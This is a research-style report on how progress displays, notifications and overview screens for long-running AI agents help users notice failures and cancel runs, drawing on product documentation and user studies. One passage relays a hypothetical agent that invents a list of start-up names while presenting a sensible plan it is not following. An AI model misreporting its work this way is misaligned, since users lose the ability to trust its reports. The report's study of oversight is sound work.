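# Progress Displays and Notifications as Prompts to Cancel Long-Running AI Agents

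## Long agent runs and the steps from a display to a cancellation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as search, a browser or a command line. A run begins with the user's request and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user stops it. Many runs last under a minute, and some last an hour. For longer runs, products commonly display progress, such as a list of the agent's steps, and notify the user when the work ends. A user who sees in the display that the run has gone wrong can cancel it. How often users cancel, and how often they are right to, depends on the steps between the display appearing and the agent stopping.

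The length of a run changes what a user can do about a mistake. When a chatbot replies in seconds, the user has no time to judge its work before the reply arrives. According to OpenAI's teaching page *search and deep research*, an ordinary ChatGPT search takes a few seconds, while deep research, in which an agent reads many sources and writes a report, takes several minutes or more. According to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's developer documentation for a similar product, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes and none may exceed 60. A typical task takes about 80 searches and costs one to three dollars. The agent makes dozens of choices during such a run, and a user can in principle judge the early ones in time to prevent the later ones.

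Runs this long are rare in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median turn of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. Longer runs leave users more time to make a correction, but also give them more reason to stop watching. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts waits of a few minutes, which users find awkward to fill, with research jobs that openly invite users to leave and promise to notify them at the end.

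### A question misread in the third minute

Suppose a user asks a research agent whether congestion charges have reduced car traffic in European cities. In the third minute, the agent misreads the question as one about air pollution. It works for twenty more minutes, finds sound studies of nitrogen dioxide in London, Stockholm and Milan, and delivers a careful, well-cited report on the wrong subject.

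The case is invented, but the fault is familiar. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies it as "Failure to Understand Requirements", in a group of failures that appear mainly in the initial stage of a run. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 research runs in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* and describe the typical harmful step as an early commitment that later steps rely on without rechecking. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes misaligned queries among the small deviations that can accumulate into failure. In the example, every search after the third minute is competent when judged on its own. Stopping the 23-minute run at minute five saves 18 minutes, compared with three at minute twenty.

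### Cancelling and the other ways to intervene

An interruption is any user action that halts the agent mid-run. A cancellation is an interruption that the user intends to be permanent. The user waiting for the pollution report has options other than cancelling.

Pausing holds the run where it is. The user might pause to read the agent's latest steps and then let it go on unchanged.

Correcting the agent mid-run means telling it that the question concerns traffic and letting it continue. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can interrupt at any time to refine the focus or change the permitted sources. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a research agent trained to take messages while it works, explains that this is useful because research requests are underspecified at the start and the user's needs emerge during the work. The agent's training examples include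 corrected facts, changed priorities and new deadlines, as well as questions about progress that should not disturb the run.

A correction can keep work that a cancellation throws away. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks, partway through, to keep the existing programming interface and change only the implementation. The old plan becomes worthless, but the code the model has already processed remains useful. Likewise, some of the pollution studies may contain traffic counts, and an agent corrected at minute eight could keep them.

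Redirecting an agent does not always work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One found that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track" and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This counts as a cancellation because the run ended, even though the developer still wanted the task done.

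A user who takes over halts the agent and does the next steps by hand, such as searching for traffic studies in the example. Rejecting the finished result happens after the run, too late to prevent any wasted work. It also requires the user to notice that a polished report answers a different question from the one they asked. Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish this review of finished work from real-time monitoring, and their interviewees had much more to say about the review.

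### Five conditions for a well-founded cancellation

For a display to cause a well-founded cancellation, five things have to happen in order:

1. The display shows the trouble.
2. The user looks at the display while the run is still going.
3. The user notices the trouble.
4. The user rightly judges that stopping is better than waiting.
5. The stop takes effect.

If any one of these steps fails, the display doesn't lead to a cancellation. If the panel beside the pollution run reads only "Searching the web", even an attentive user has no information for deciding whether to cancel. Display contents vary by product and setting. Google, for instance, turns off summaries of the research agent's reasoning by default in its developer interface. If the panel does list the searches but the user has gone to lunch, the list makes no difference until minute 23.

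Users can look at a display and still miss a relevant line, since a line about nitrogen dioxide may be one of eighty search queries. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and most described the trace, the record of the run shown to the user, as illegible. One said "I don't know what it's doing", and another reported often missing the end of a run while watching for it. Still, looking at the display does sometimes lead to a cancellation. A third interviewee saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped the run.

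A user who has noticed the nitrogen dioxide searches still has to decide what they mean. The agent may be looking for the traffic counts in those studies. Or it may have drifted from the question and be about to return to it through self-recovery, which means correcting its own error as it continues working. The display can also mislead. Kimi's *Deep Research stuck or not returning results*, a help page for a Chinese research agent, warns that the task may still be running when the page has stopped refreshing, and asks users not to click "Stop generating".

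Finally, the agent has to stop. *Serving a Revisable World* divides this into several jobs for the server, which must hold back output already queued from the abandoned work and end the computation still in progress. Some effects remain after a clean halt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and it assigns responsibility for reversing effects as well as for halting the agent. There is little to reverse if the agent was halfway through writing a report on air pollution, but more if it has been sending emails.

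A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let p₁ be the probability that the display shows the trouble in a failing run, and let p₂ to p₅ be the probabilities of the later events, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability that the display leads to a well-founded cancellation is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If every factor were 0.8, a figure made up for illustration, the product would be about 0.33. A perfect display (p₁ = 1) would raise it only to 0.41 if the other factors stayed the same. If users look at one failing run in ten, improving the display cannot raise the product above 0.1 unless it also leads more users to look. Raising one factor can also lower another. For example, a fuller trace shows more of the trouble but takes longer to read.

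People also cancel without reading a trace. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took an unusually long run as a sign that something was wrong, and a user needs only the elapsed time to see that a run is unusually long.

### Justified and mistaken stops

A comparison of displays needs to distinguish timely justified stops from mistaken stops. A timely justified stop ends a run that was heading for a useless result, early enough to save a worthwhile part of the work. A mistaken stop ends a run that would have succeeded. Cancelling the pollution run at minute five is a timely justified stop. If the agent had opened the pollution studies only for their traffic counts and would have delivered the right report at minute 23, the same click at minute five, made for the same visible reason, would be a mistaken stop.

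A count of cancellations adds the two together. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. The researchers trained a small model to watch coding agents and stop runs that looked likely to fail, then tested it on runs whose outcomes were known. Because the monitor is a program, the figures don't show how human users behave, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who stops runs. The table gives numbers per 100 runs, calculated from the published rates and rounded, for agents built on two open-weight Qwen models. A stricter setting allows the monitor to stop fewer successful runs.

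| Agent and setting | Runs stopped | Of these, would have failed | Of these, would have succeeded | Failing runs not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, strict | 13 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, loose | 39 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, intermediate | 39 | 32 | 7 | 20 |

Loosening the setting for the larger model triples the number of stops and multiplies the number of mistaken stops by five. A log of cancellations would show the same total for the two rows with 39 stops, but one row has more than twice as many mistaken stops as the other. This is partly because the smaller model fails more often, so a stop is more likely to hit a failing run. Counts of cancellations leave out the runs in the last column because nobody stopped them.

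The count is even more mixed with human users. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) observes that people interrupt long web tasks to examine partial results or revise their goals, as well as to correct errors. The reasons Anthropic identified for interrupting Claude Code include some unrelated to a failing run: the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Stops of this kind are neither justified nor mistaken in the sense used here.

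Even when a user confirms that the agent has made a real error, the run may still succeed. In the research runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues examined, 97.3% of the failed runs contained at least one harmful error, but so did 36.9% of the successful ones. These shares and the total of 1,890 runs containing errors imply that roughly a quarter of the runs with an error still reached the right answer, so a user who stopped at every such error would have been wrong about that often. The annotators did not count failed searches or mistakes from which the agent recovered, though a watching user would see those too. The models date from 2025, and the proportion may differ for newer ones.

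What decides the matter is how the run would have ended, and a cancellation removes the chance to find out. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to estimate it for coding agents. They restored the state of a failed run as it stood after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted the successes. They call the resulting probability the prefix value:

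V(hₜ) = Pr(success | the history hₜ up to step t, with the remaining budget of steps).

On this measure, a stop is justified when V is so low that waiting is the worse choice. The exact threshold depends on how much is lost by stopping a run that would have succeeded and by waiting on one that fails. Even a justified stop can end a run that would have succeeded, and if V is 0.1, this is true of one run in ten.

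In 47 failed runs of the researchers' main agent, the largest drop in V came at a median of 28% of the way through, usually before the agent had edited any code. Visible mistakes were a poor guide to where this drop occurred. Four AI models marked the first mistake in each run, and the chance of success did not fall at about two-thirds of the marked steps. A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better on a smaller sample, where V did not drop at five of the ten marked steps tested. These are small numbers from one kind of task. The method also needs an environment that researchers can restore exactly, which is possible for a self-contained copy of a code repository but seldom for the live web, where the congestion-charge agent searches.

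## What agent products show while they work

A display may or may not show the problems in a failing run, depending on the product, the user's settings and how progress information reaches the screen.

### Deep-research tools

ChatGPT's deep research proposes a plan, which the user can edit before the work starts. Users can then follow the run in real time, and a guide from OpenAI tells them to watch "the live progress and the running plan". MacRumors (2026) reported that plan editing, progress tracking and the option to change direction mid-run were part of a redesign in February 2026. The finished report comes with an activity history. A user who was away can learn from it, for example, that the agent turned to air pollution in the third minute, but only after the run has ended and can no longer be cancelled.

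In Gemini, users have to open the details themselves. Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* describes two options that appear while the agent works: "Sites browsed" and "Show thinking", which opens an account of the steps the model is taking. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* gives the usual wait as 5 to 10 minutes and tells users they can leave the chat. The research continues even if they turn off the computer, according to a Google product page. Kimi gives a typical time of 10 to 25 minutes and also lets users leave.

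All three products tell users when a report is finished. OpenAI and Kimi promise a notification. Gemini's mobile app sends one to the device, but its web app puts the notice next to the chat thread, so users see it only if they return to Gemini.

### What users of research displays could not see

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of deep-research tools before building their own research agent. Each participant gave a task of their choice to their preferred tool. If the tool showed its progress, they watched and said aloud when and how they would want to step in.

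The researchers concluded that most commercial tools show some of the process, but that these displays are typically "simplified and incomplete". One user of OpenAI's tool could see that it was searching or reading, but said, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading." A user would need that detail to catch the pollution error. Three participants had trouble understanding the overall state of the research, and another could not tell how the agent's actions depended on one another.

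Another participant could see from the display that the research was drifting from what they had expected, but had no way to intervene and could only "watch helplessly". ChatGPT's current interface has a control for this, so the complaint may describe an older version.

The study had only eight participants, two of whom had experience developing such systems. The researchers also asked for tasks that participants would want to take an active part in, which probably made them want more detail. People who ask a routine question may want less.

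Pan and colleagues then built an agent that shows three linked views: a running narrative, a graph of which actions used which results, and cards with the full text of searches and web pages. To keep this readable, it divides the run at milestones and collapses most entries in the graph. Fifteen frequent users gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for making the process transparent. They could compare it only with their memory of other tools, and the ratings don't show whether they would cancel a failing run earlier.

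### Coding agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sidebar that can show the plan, sources, output files and a task summary, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*. Another pane shows code changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) explains that users can choose Coding mode, which shows the specific commands the agent is running, or Default, which shows less. Someone using Default may therefore be less likely to notice a command running in the wrong folder.

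The display can also change between versions of the app. In July 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). In a forum post, *How do I show the live Codex task-progress view*, a user asked how to get the older app's live panel in the merged app. The user described the panel as showing a timer reading "Working for 2m 11s", the current activity and the commands being run.

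By default, Codex notifies users when a task finishes or needs approval while the app is in the background, but they can choose to be notified always or never. 9to5Mac reported in May 2026 that phone notifications were available for both events. But a user's post, *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, calls approval requests too easy to miss, so a run can sit blocked while its owner assumes it is working.

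GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, keeps a log of each session. GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025) says users can read the rationale for the agent's code changes as they happen. An agent may also hand parts of a task to subagents, helper agents with their own conversations. GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot's display in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, shows each subagent's model, elapsed time and active tool call, and lets the user open its conversation.

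Claude Code can run sessions in the background with no terminal window attached. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can view these sessions at three levels of detail: a one-line row, a panel with the latest output, and the full conversation. The rows appear in agent view, a screen that Anthropic still labels a research preview. While agent view is open, Claude Code sends a notification when a session on the user's machine finishes, fails or needs input.

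### Agents that operate a browser or computer

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, its earlier general-purpose agent, and directs users to ChatGPT Work instead, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes two displays in the older product: an activity view, which showed reasoning and actions, and a desktop view, which showed "abstracted representations" of the windows in use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users could also ask for a progress summary, and the phone app notified them when the task ended.

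ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, can work on tasks for hours. OpenAI suggests checking their status from a phone between meetings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that chats running in the cloud sync across web, mobile and desktop, so the user can keep following the progress display on another device.

Whether users can watch an agent's browser live depends on where the browser runs. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* distinguishes the desktop app's built-in browser, where users can follow, inspect and annotate the page, from a cloud browser that handles delegated tasks remotely. The cloud browser keeps working after the user leaves the conversation and pauses when it needs information or confirmation.

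| Product | Visible during the run | After the user leaves | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Plan and live progress | Activity history stays with the report | Report ready |
| Gemini Deep Research | Thinking and sites, if opened | Run continues, even with the computer off | Report ready: on the phone, or beside the web chat |
| Kimi Deep Research | Progress page that may stop refreshing | Run continues | Report ready |
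| Codex | Plan, sources, files, summary; commands if set | Cloud runs continue; local runs may stop if the computer sleeps | Task complete or approval needed |
| Claude Code, background sessions | Status line, latest output or full conversation | Run continues with the terminal closed | Finished, failed or input needed, while agent view is open |
| ChatGPT Work | Progress, questions and approvals | Cloud runs continue and sync across devices | Push notices for scheduled tasks, adjustable |

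The notices in the table tell the user that a run has ended or needs their attention. An agent that has misread the question has no reason to ask for help, so the user in the congestion-charge example would receive the first notice at minute 23. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay by a usability consultant, recommends also notifying users when a run reaches a milestone or an anomaly is detected.

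### How progress reaches the screen

Some agent programs send a stream of events as they work. The Agent Client Protocol is a common format that lets code editors display agents from different companies. In the preview of the protocol's second version, *Prompt Lifecycle* defines separate event types for the agent's messages and its reasoning. The stream also carries tool activity and changes of state, so an editor can show a command and hide the reasoning about it, or the reverse.

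Streams can also omit or repeat text. Agno's *Gemini Interactions*, documentation for a third-party programming toolkit, warns that Gemini's research stream may deliver only the final result unless the developer turns on thinking summaries. It adds that the complete report can arrive again after its text has already been streamed, and advises treating streamed text as provisional.

Other programs poll, requesting the run's status from the server at intervals. A sample program from Google waits five seconds between requests, a delay that hardly matters in a 20-minute run. According to Google's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the status changes directly from "in_progress" to "completed" or "failed", so it doesn't show how far the run has progressed. The sample checks only for "completed", so a program copied from it would keep waiting after a failure.

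A status of "in_progress" also looks the same whether the agent is working or has stalled. In the forum report *Gemini Deep Research Interactions stuck in in_progress after May 26 schema migration*, a developer described runs that stayed "in_progress" when polled, while the same product worked normally through Google's web interface. Someone watching only the status would have had only the elapsed time to help them decide whether to wait or cancel.

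Screenshots show the agent's screen at single moments and omit what happened in between. ChatGPT agent worked from screenshots of a virtual browser and kept them in the conversation history, but took none while the user was in control, to protect passwords. OpenAI's page on the cloud browser says the final screenshot can be blank even though the task has completed, and that on an iPhone a task may look paused after the user approves an action. Either fault could lead a user to repeat or abandon work that was going well.

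Finally, a model can write the progress report. Each row in Claude Code's agent view contains a one-line summary written by a small, cheap model. The program requests a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during a long turn. Between requests, it updates the text at most once every 15 seconds, using the session's recent output. The summary saves the user from reading the transcript, but a second model selects the details it includes. If a user asked for research on how congestion charges affected traffic in Stockholm, and the agent was researching their effect on pollution instead, "Reviewing evidence on congestion charges in Stockholm" would be a fair summary of either task.

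### Records and self-reports

A trace usually mixes two kinds of information. The software records some of it without relying on the model's judgment: which command ran, what the tool returned, which address the browser opened, which lines of a file changed and how long it all took. The model writes the rest, including the plan, the explanation of each step and the statement that the work is finished. An interface may show both in the same typeface.

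Pan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent departing from its stated plan. A recruiter asks their agent to find company founders, and the agent works through what it presents as a list of start-ups. The web requests for many of them return "404 file not found". The recruiter checks the original list and discovers that the agent made those names up. The plan was sensible, and only the error messages and the original list showed that the agent wasn't following it.

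Self-reports are still useful because a record of an agent's actions seldom includes their purpose. A logged search for nitrogen dioxide, for example, doesn't show why the agent ran it, but the explanation beside the query might, if it is accurate. Users who can see both can check one against the other, which they can't do if the display replaces the queries with a summary.

The software often records more than it shows. Codex can export logs of its events, labelled with the model, conversation and permission settings, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The export is off by default and omits the text of users' prompts unless someone chooses to include it. The compliance logs OpenAI offered companies for ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions on the virtual computer. OpenAI describes the equivalent logs for ChatGPT Work as covering both. Such logs can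 help an administrator investigate a bad run later, but they help the person waiting for it only if the display uses the same data.

### Why a percentage bar is rare

A percentage bar divides the work done by the total work. When a computer copies a file, it knows the total from the start. A research agent doesn't, because what it finds determines what it does next. Pan and colleagues write this as

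aₜ₊₁ = f(Aₜ, Iₜ),

where Aₜ is the list of actions taken up to step t, Iₜ is the information gathered by then, and f is the decision of the agent, or of the user who steps in. The run ends at the first step where the decision is to finish. Its length therefore depends on web pages the agent has not yet opened.

Suppose the agent in the congestion-charge example plans to examine four cities and has finished two. A progress bar based on that plan shows 50%. If the agent then finds a survey that names four more cities with similar charges and adds them to the plan, the bar falls to 25%, even though no work has been lost.

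Even with a fixed plan, the percentage of steps completed is a poor measure of progress if some steps take much longer than others. Nielsen imagines a plan of 100 steps, of which 80 are trivial and 20 are heavy. Suppose, for illustration, that each trivial step takes three seconds and each heavy one three minutes. Finishing the first 80 steps would then take 4 minutes of a 64-minute run, so a count of steps would show 80% when about 6% of the time had passed. Nielsen recommends basing the percentage on estimated time and giving the finishing time as a range that narrows during the run. In one of the essay's examples, a forecast of four to twelve hours becomes 6.3 to 7.1 hours by the second hour. This works better with a plan that stays fixed throughout, as the essay recommends, than in open-ended research, where a good agent should be free to change its plan when it learns something.

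Several other measures stand in for the bar:

- Elapsed time is exact, but users need to know how long such runs normally take. OpenAI gives a range of 5 to 30 minutes for deep research, so a run in its sixth minute could be almost finished or only a fifth of the way through.
- A count of steps or websites rises as long as the agent is active, including when it is going in circles.
- Token use measures how much text the model has processed. A related figure, which OpenAI lets Codex users look up with a status command, is how much of the model's limited working text is in use. It can fall during a run, because the program condenses earlier material to make room.
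- A plan or checklist, such as the task list in Claude Code, breaks the work into parts the user can recognise. The agent writes the items and can add new ones, and a ticked item may mean only that the agent considers it done.

In the congestion-charge run, all four measures would look normal at minute ten. The timer is within the usual range, the number of sites is growing, and the agent has marked London as done. These measures help a user judge whether the agent is still active and perhaps when it will finish, but they don't show that it is looking for the wrong thing.

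Nielsen proposes adding "conceptual breadcrumbs", short summaries of the agent's findings and decisions at important points. A user who had asked about traffic would see from "Nitrogen dioxide fell after Stockholm introduced its charge" that the agent had misread the question, whereas "Downloaded paper 245" shows only activity. The proposal is based on Nielsen's experience as a designer, and the essay includes no experiment showing that users intervene sooner. Breadcrumbs are also self-reports, so they have the weaknesses already described.

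### Several agents on one screen

Someone running five agents at once cannot read five traces, so overview screens reduce each run to a line or a tile. One such screen is the Agents window in VS Code, which Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* (2026) presents as a place to run parallel sessions and review their changes. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with the New Agents Window in VS Code 1.120* (2026) describes its main areas as a session list, a panel for customising agents, the chat, and a panel of file changes. The session list combines Copilot and Claude sessions from different projects, but the list in the editor's ordinary chat panel shows only sessions from the open project, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code*.

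Claude Code's agent view sorts its rows by state. Sessions that are ready for review or need input come first, followed by those still working and then those that have completed. The Completed group includes failed and stopped sessions as well as finished ones, so the user has to check the icon or summary to tell them apart. The age on each row counts from the session's creation, so a session that has spent most of an hour waiting for an answer can look like a long run. The preview panel shows the waiting time on a separate line. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, instead described the time on the row as when the user last interacted with the session.

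Even an overview can be hard to scan. On the forum for Cursor, another AI code editor, Richard_Pickett complained that the Agents sidebar buried two or three active conversations in what amounted to an archive. A reply noted that Cursor could already group sessions by status with active work at the top, hide finished sessions, and keep several chats open together in a tiled layout.

Codex has an even smaller display, an animated "pet" that floats above other windows. It shows whether the agent is running, waiting for input or ready for review, and a short line on its progress, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*. Since July 2026, business users can also ask about their agents by voice and coordinate several in one conversation, according to OpenAI's release notes. A spoken answer reveals even less of the trace than a row does.

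These screens direct attention to agents that have finished or have a question. An agent researching the wrong subject would appear in Claude Code's list under Working, below the sessions that need a reply, with a plausible summary beside its name. The user would have to open that session to find the error, but nothing on the screen would mark it as urgent.

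## Whether users watch a run in progress

A display can lead to a cancellation only if the user looks at it before the run ends. Studies of how often users look have produced seemingly conflicting results. In interviews from 2025, experienced developers said they rarely watched their agents work. In a survey a year later, more than half of the developers said they watched theirs. Researchers who logged short waits found that people left the agent's page during nearly half of them.

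### What users say they do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, without defining oversight for them. The developers said a lot about preparing the agent, planning the work with it and reviewing the result. They rarely monitored the run itself, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. Those who did open a log or a reasoning trace usually skimmed it.

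The developers also kept agents on course by drafting plans with them beforehand and splitting large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. One developer found that following and criticising every step took too long, and switched to writing detailed specifications for the agent to work from. During a run, some developers treated the length of the run or the conversation as a warning sign. One of them said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent "starts doing random things".

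An unusually long run time appears late, and some failing runs end before reaching it. The 23-minute run on air pollution is within the normal range for deep research, so a user who waits for an unusual duration would have no reason to stop it.

Some developers also doubted that they could correct a mistake during the run. Two called such attempts inefficient and unreliable. One of them, mentioned earlier, restarts the agent because redirecting it doesn't work. If the run takes only a minute, this developer loses little by letting the agent finish before restarting it, and so has little reason to watch for mistakes.

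Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking them to think about the past month or a recent typical one. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers gave these reasons for intervening:

- The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
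- It changed more than the developer had requested (51%).
- It was about to modify files it should not touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

To notice any of the first three, a developer has to compare the agent's work with what they wanted, as the user in the pollution example would. The percentages don't show where developers noticed the problem. Some may have seen it in a request for approval or in finished code, without watching the run.

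Wu and colleagues also asked developers when they wanted an agent to pause and check in. Among those who had intervened because a run took too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Other gaps were similar but smaller. For example, 66% of those who had intervened over a misunderstood task wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the rest. The researchers conclude that developers want agents to pause at the points where they have seen them go wrong. The survey can't establish that the bad experience came first, but the preference makes practical sense, because developers who already treat a long run as a warning sign would no longer have to track the time themselves.

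Monitoring agents takes effort, especially while doing other work. Developers who found this combination more demanding tended to agree more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a moderate correlation of 0.34). They were also somewhat more likely to agree that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand.

Developers may want to see more of a run without actually watching it. In 35% of the answers to the survey's question about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that show what they are doing and why, or that communicate more openly in other ways. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

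Pu and colleagues took more care to avoid general statements about habits, asking their 12 interviewees to go through their last two or three waits. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. At least nine of the 12 must have both watched and switched to other work, so it makes little sense to divide users into those who watch and those who leave.

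### What logs and recordings show

Pu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 16 employees of a large technology company. Eight made short promotional videos, and eight built small web applications. Each participant did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the agent's ordinary page and one with a side panel added to it. The researchers encouraged participants to do whatever they normally would while waiting, as long as they kept the agent's page open. Software recorded the length of each wait and whether the participant was on the agent's browser tab.

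Without the panel, participants waited 56 times, for a median of 76 seconds. They spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab during 26 of the waits. One answered a manager's questions, and another shopped for a gift and checked messages. Ten of the 16 participants were not quite happy with how they had spent the waiting time. Six also described having to interrupt a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them.

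They did not spend all of the other 65% watching the agent. The software counted time in other applications separately from time on other tabs, so they spent some of the remainder outside the browser. An open tab also doesn't show where someone is looking. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone, choosing it so that the agent would remain visible, and the log would show that participant as present throughout.

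What the page displayed also made a difference. Participants left the page far more when making videos, where they saw little more than a spinner until the clip was finished, than when programming, where they could follow the reasoning and the growing code. Each group had only eight people, and the tasks differed in other ways, but the pattern fits what the participants said.

Another set of recordings suggests that people may stay even when there is little to see. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied graduate students building websites with Lovable, a service that turns written instructions into working sites. Nine students recorded their screens while saying their thoughts aloud. The recordings contain 54 periods in which Lovable was generating something, with an average length of just over two minutes. The students spent this time as follows:

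| Activity while Lovable worked | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Watching the spinner | 61% |
| Looking at the preview of the site | 20% |
| Doing something productive | 13% |
| Idle | 6% |

An AI model assigned these categories second by second, and people were still checking its classifications when the paper appeared. The students also knew they were recording themselves, which may have kept them on the page. Like a tab log, a screen recording can't show whether a student is watching the spinner or looking at a phone.

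Even if the figures are right, most of this watching could not have given the students good grounds to cancel, because a spinner shows nothing about the quality of the work. The students also watched only briefly, turning to something else after a median of eight seconds. The productive share rose from 9% in the first half of each student's waits to 17% in the second half, so they may have been learning to use the time differently.

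Eye tracking would solve only part of the measurement problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people wear glasses that recorded their gaze while they worked with a coding agent. General patterns of eye movement were an unreliable sign of whether someone was checking the agent's code effectively. The share of the task spent not typing was more informative, and it was larger among people who found a hidden defect. The study concerned the checking of completed code, but it is also a reason to be cautious about logs of waiting, since someone who isn't touching the keyboard may be reading closely or daydreaming.

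### A panel that kept people on the page

Sidecar, the side panel in the experiment by Pu and colleagues, was meant to give people something useful to do without leaving the agent's page. In it, users can ask a second AI model about the run or work out their next instruction with it. The second model can read the main agent's conversation, its reasoning and the code or images it has produced so far, but can't change the main agent's work. Nothing goes to the main agent until the user sends it.

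Below the chat are two short lists that change during the run. One contains suggested ideas to explore. The other, "Decisions worth reviewing", contains choices the main agent has made that the user's request left open. In the researchers' example, one entry is the formula that an agent building an app for shared dinners has picked for the number of dishes per guest. The user can open the entry to see the code. In the congestion-charge run, an entry might read "Measuring the effect of the charges by nitrogen dioxide levels", which would be much easier to notice than one search query among eighty.

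Participants stayed on the page far more when they had the panel, although the waits were about as long:

| | Ordinary page | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits logged | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the tab | 26 | 7 |
| "My attention drifted away" (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

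The rise in mental demand came partly from thinking harder about the task, which participants welcomed. But they also had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the main agent's work. This was hardest when a suggestion concerned work several steps ahead or when new ones arrived in quick succession. One participant, a designer without a programming background, did not find entries about algorithms useful and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

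Six participants found decisions they didn't want during the run. One saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. With the ordinary page, the same participant had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. Another interrupted the agent because of a flagged departure from the prompt, and said this could save tokens.

These accounts are the most direct evidence in the study that a display can prompt someone to step in, but the survey results are less clear. Participants' median rating for noticing choices they had not asked for was 6 with the panel and 5 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings of how well they understood what the agent was doing also did not differ significantly (5.0 with the panel and 4.5 without it). With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.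 It also didn't test whether the interruptions were justified.

The longer time on the page also doesn't mean that people watched the agent more. Many participants said they paid attention to the panel instead of the code in the main chat. Fourteen of the 16 typed messages in the panel, and that time counts as time on the agent's tab. The panel gave them a reason to stay, and some of them learned about the run from the list of decisions. The experiment tested the chat and the lists together, so its results don't separate their effects. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, which might fade with regular use.

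A display devoted to the trace can also hold people's attention, at least in a laboratory. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface for following and directing coding agents, and reports a test with eight participants. Six spent most of their interaction time in the panel showing the trace, and the other two spent more than half of theirs in the panel for talking to the agent. All eight were sharing their screens with researchers and thinking aloud, so the result shows that people can use such a trace, but not that they would open it on an ordinary working day.

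### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for the gap between "rarely" and 57%.

| Study | People | Evidence | Typical length of a run or wait | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 experienced developers | Interviews, 2025 | Under a minute or so; a few of 15–25 minutes | Rarely monitored |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers in 25 countries | Survey, 2026 | Not given | 57% watch and intervene |
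| Pu and colleagues, interviews | 12 frequent users | Accounts of recent waits | 15 seconds to several minutes | 10 often watch; 11 also do other work |
| Pu and colleagues, experiment | 16 employees | Browser logs | 76 seconds | 35% of waiting time on other tabs |
| Boussioux and colleagues | 9 students | Screen recordings | About 2 minutes | 61% of waiting time watching a spinner |

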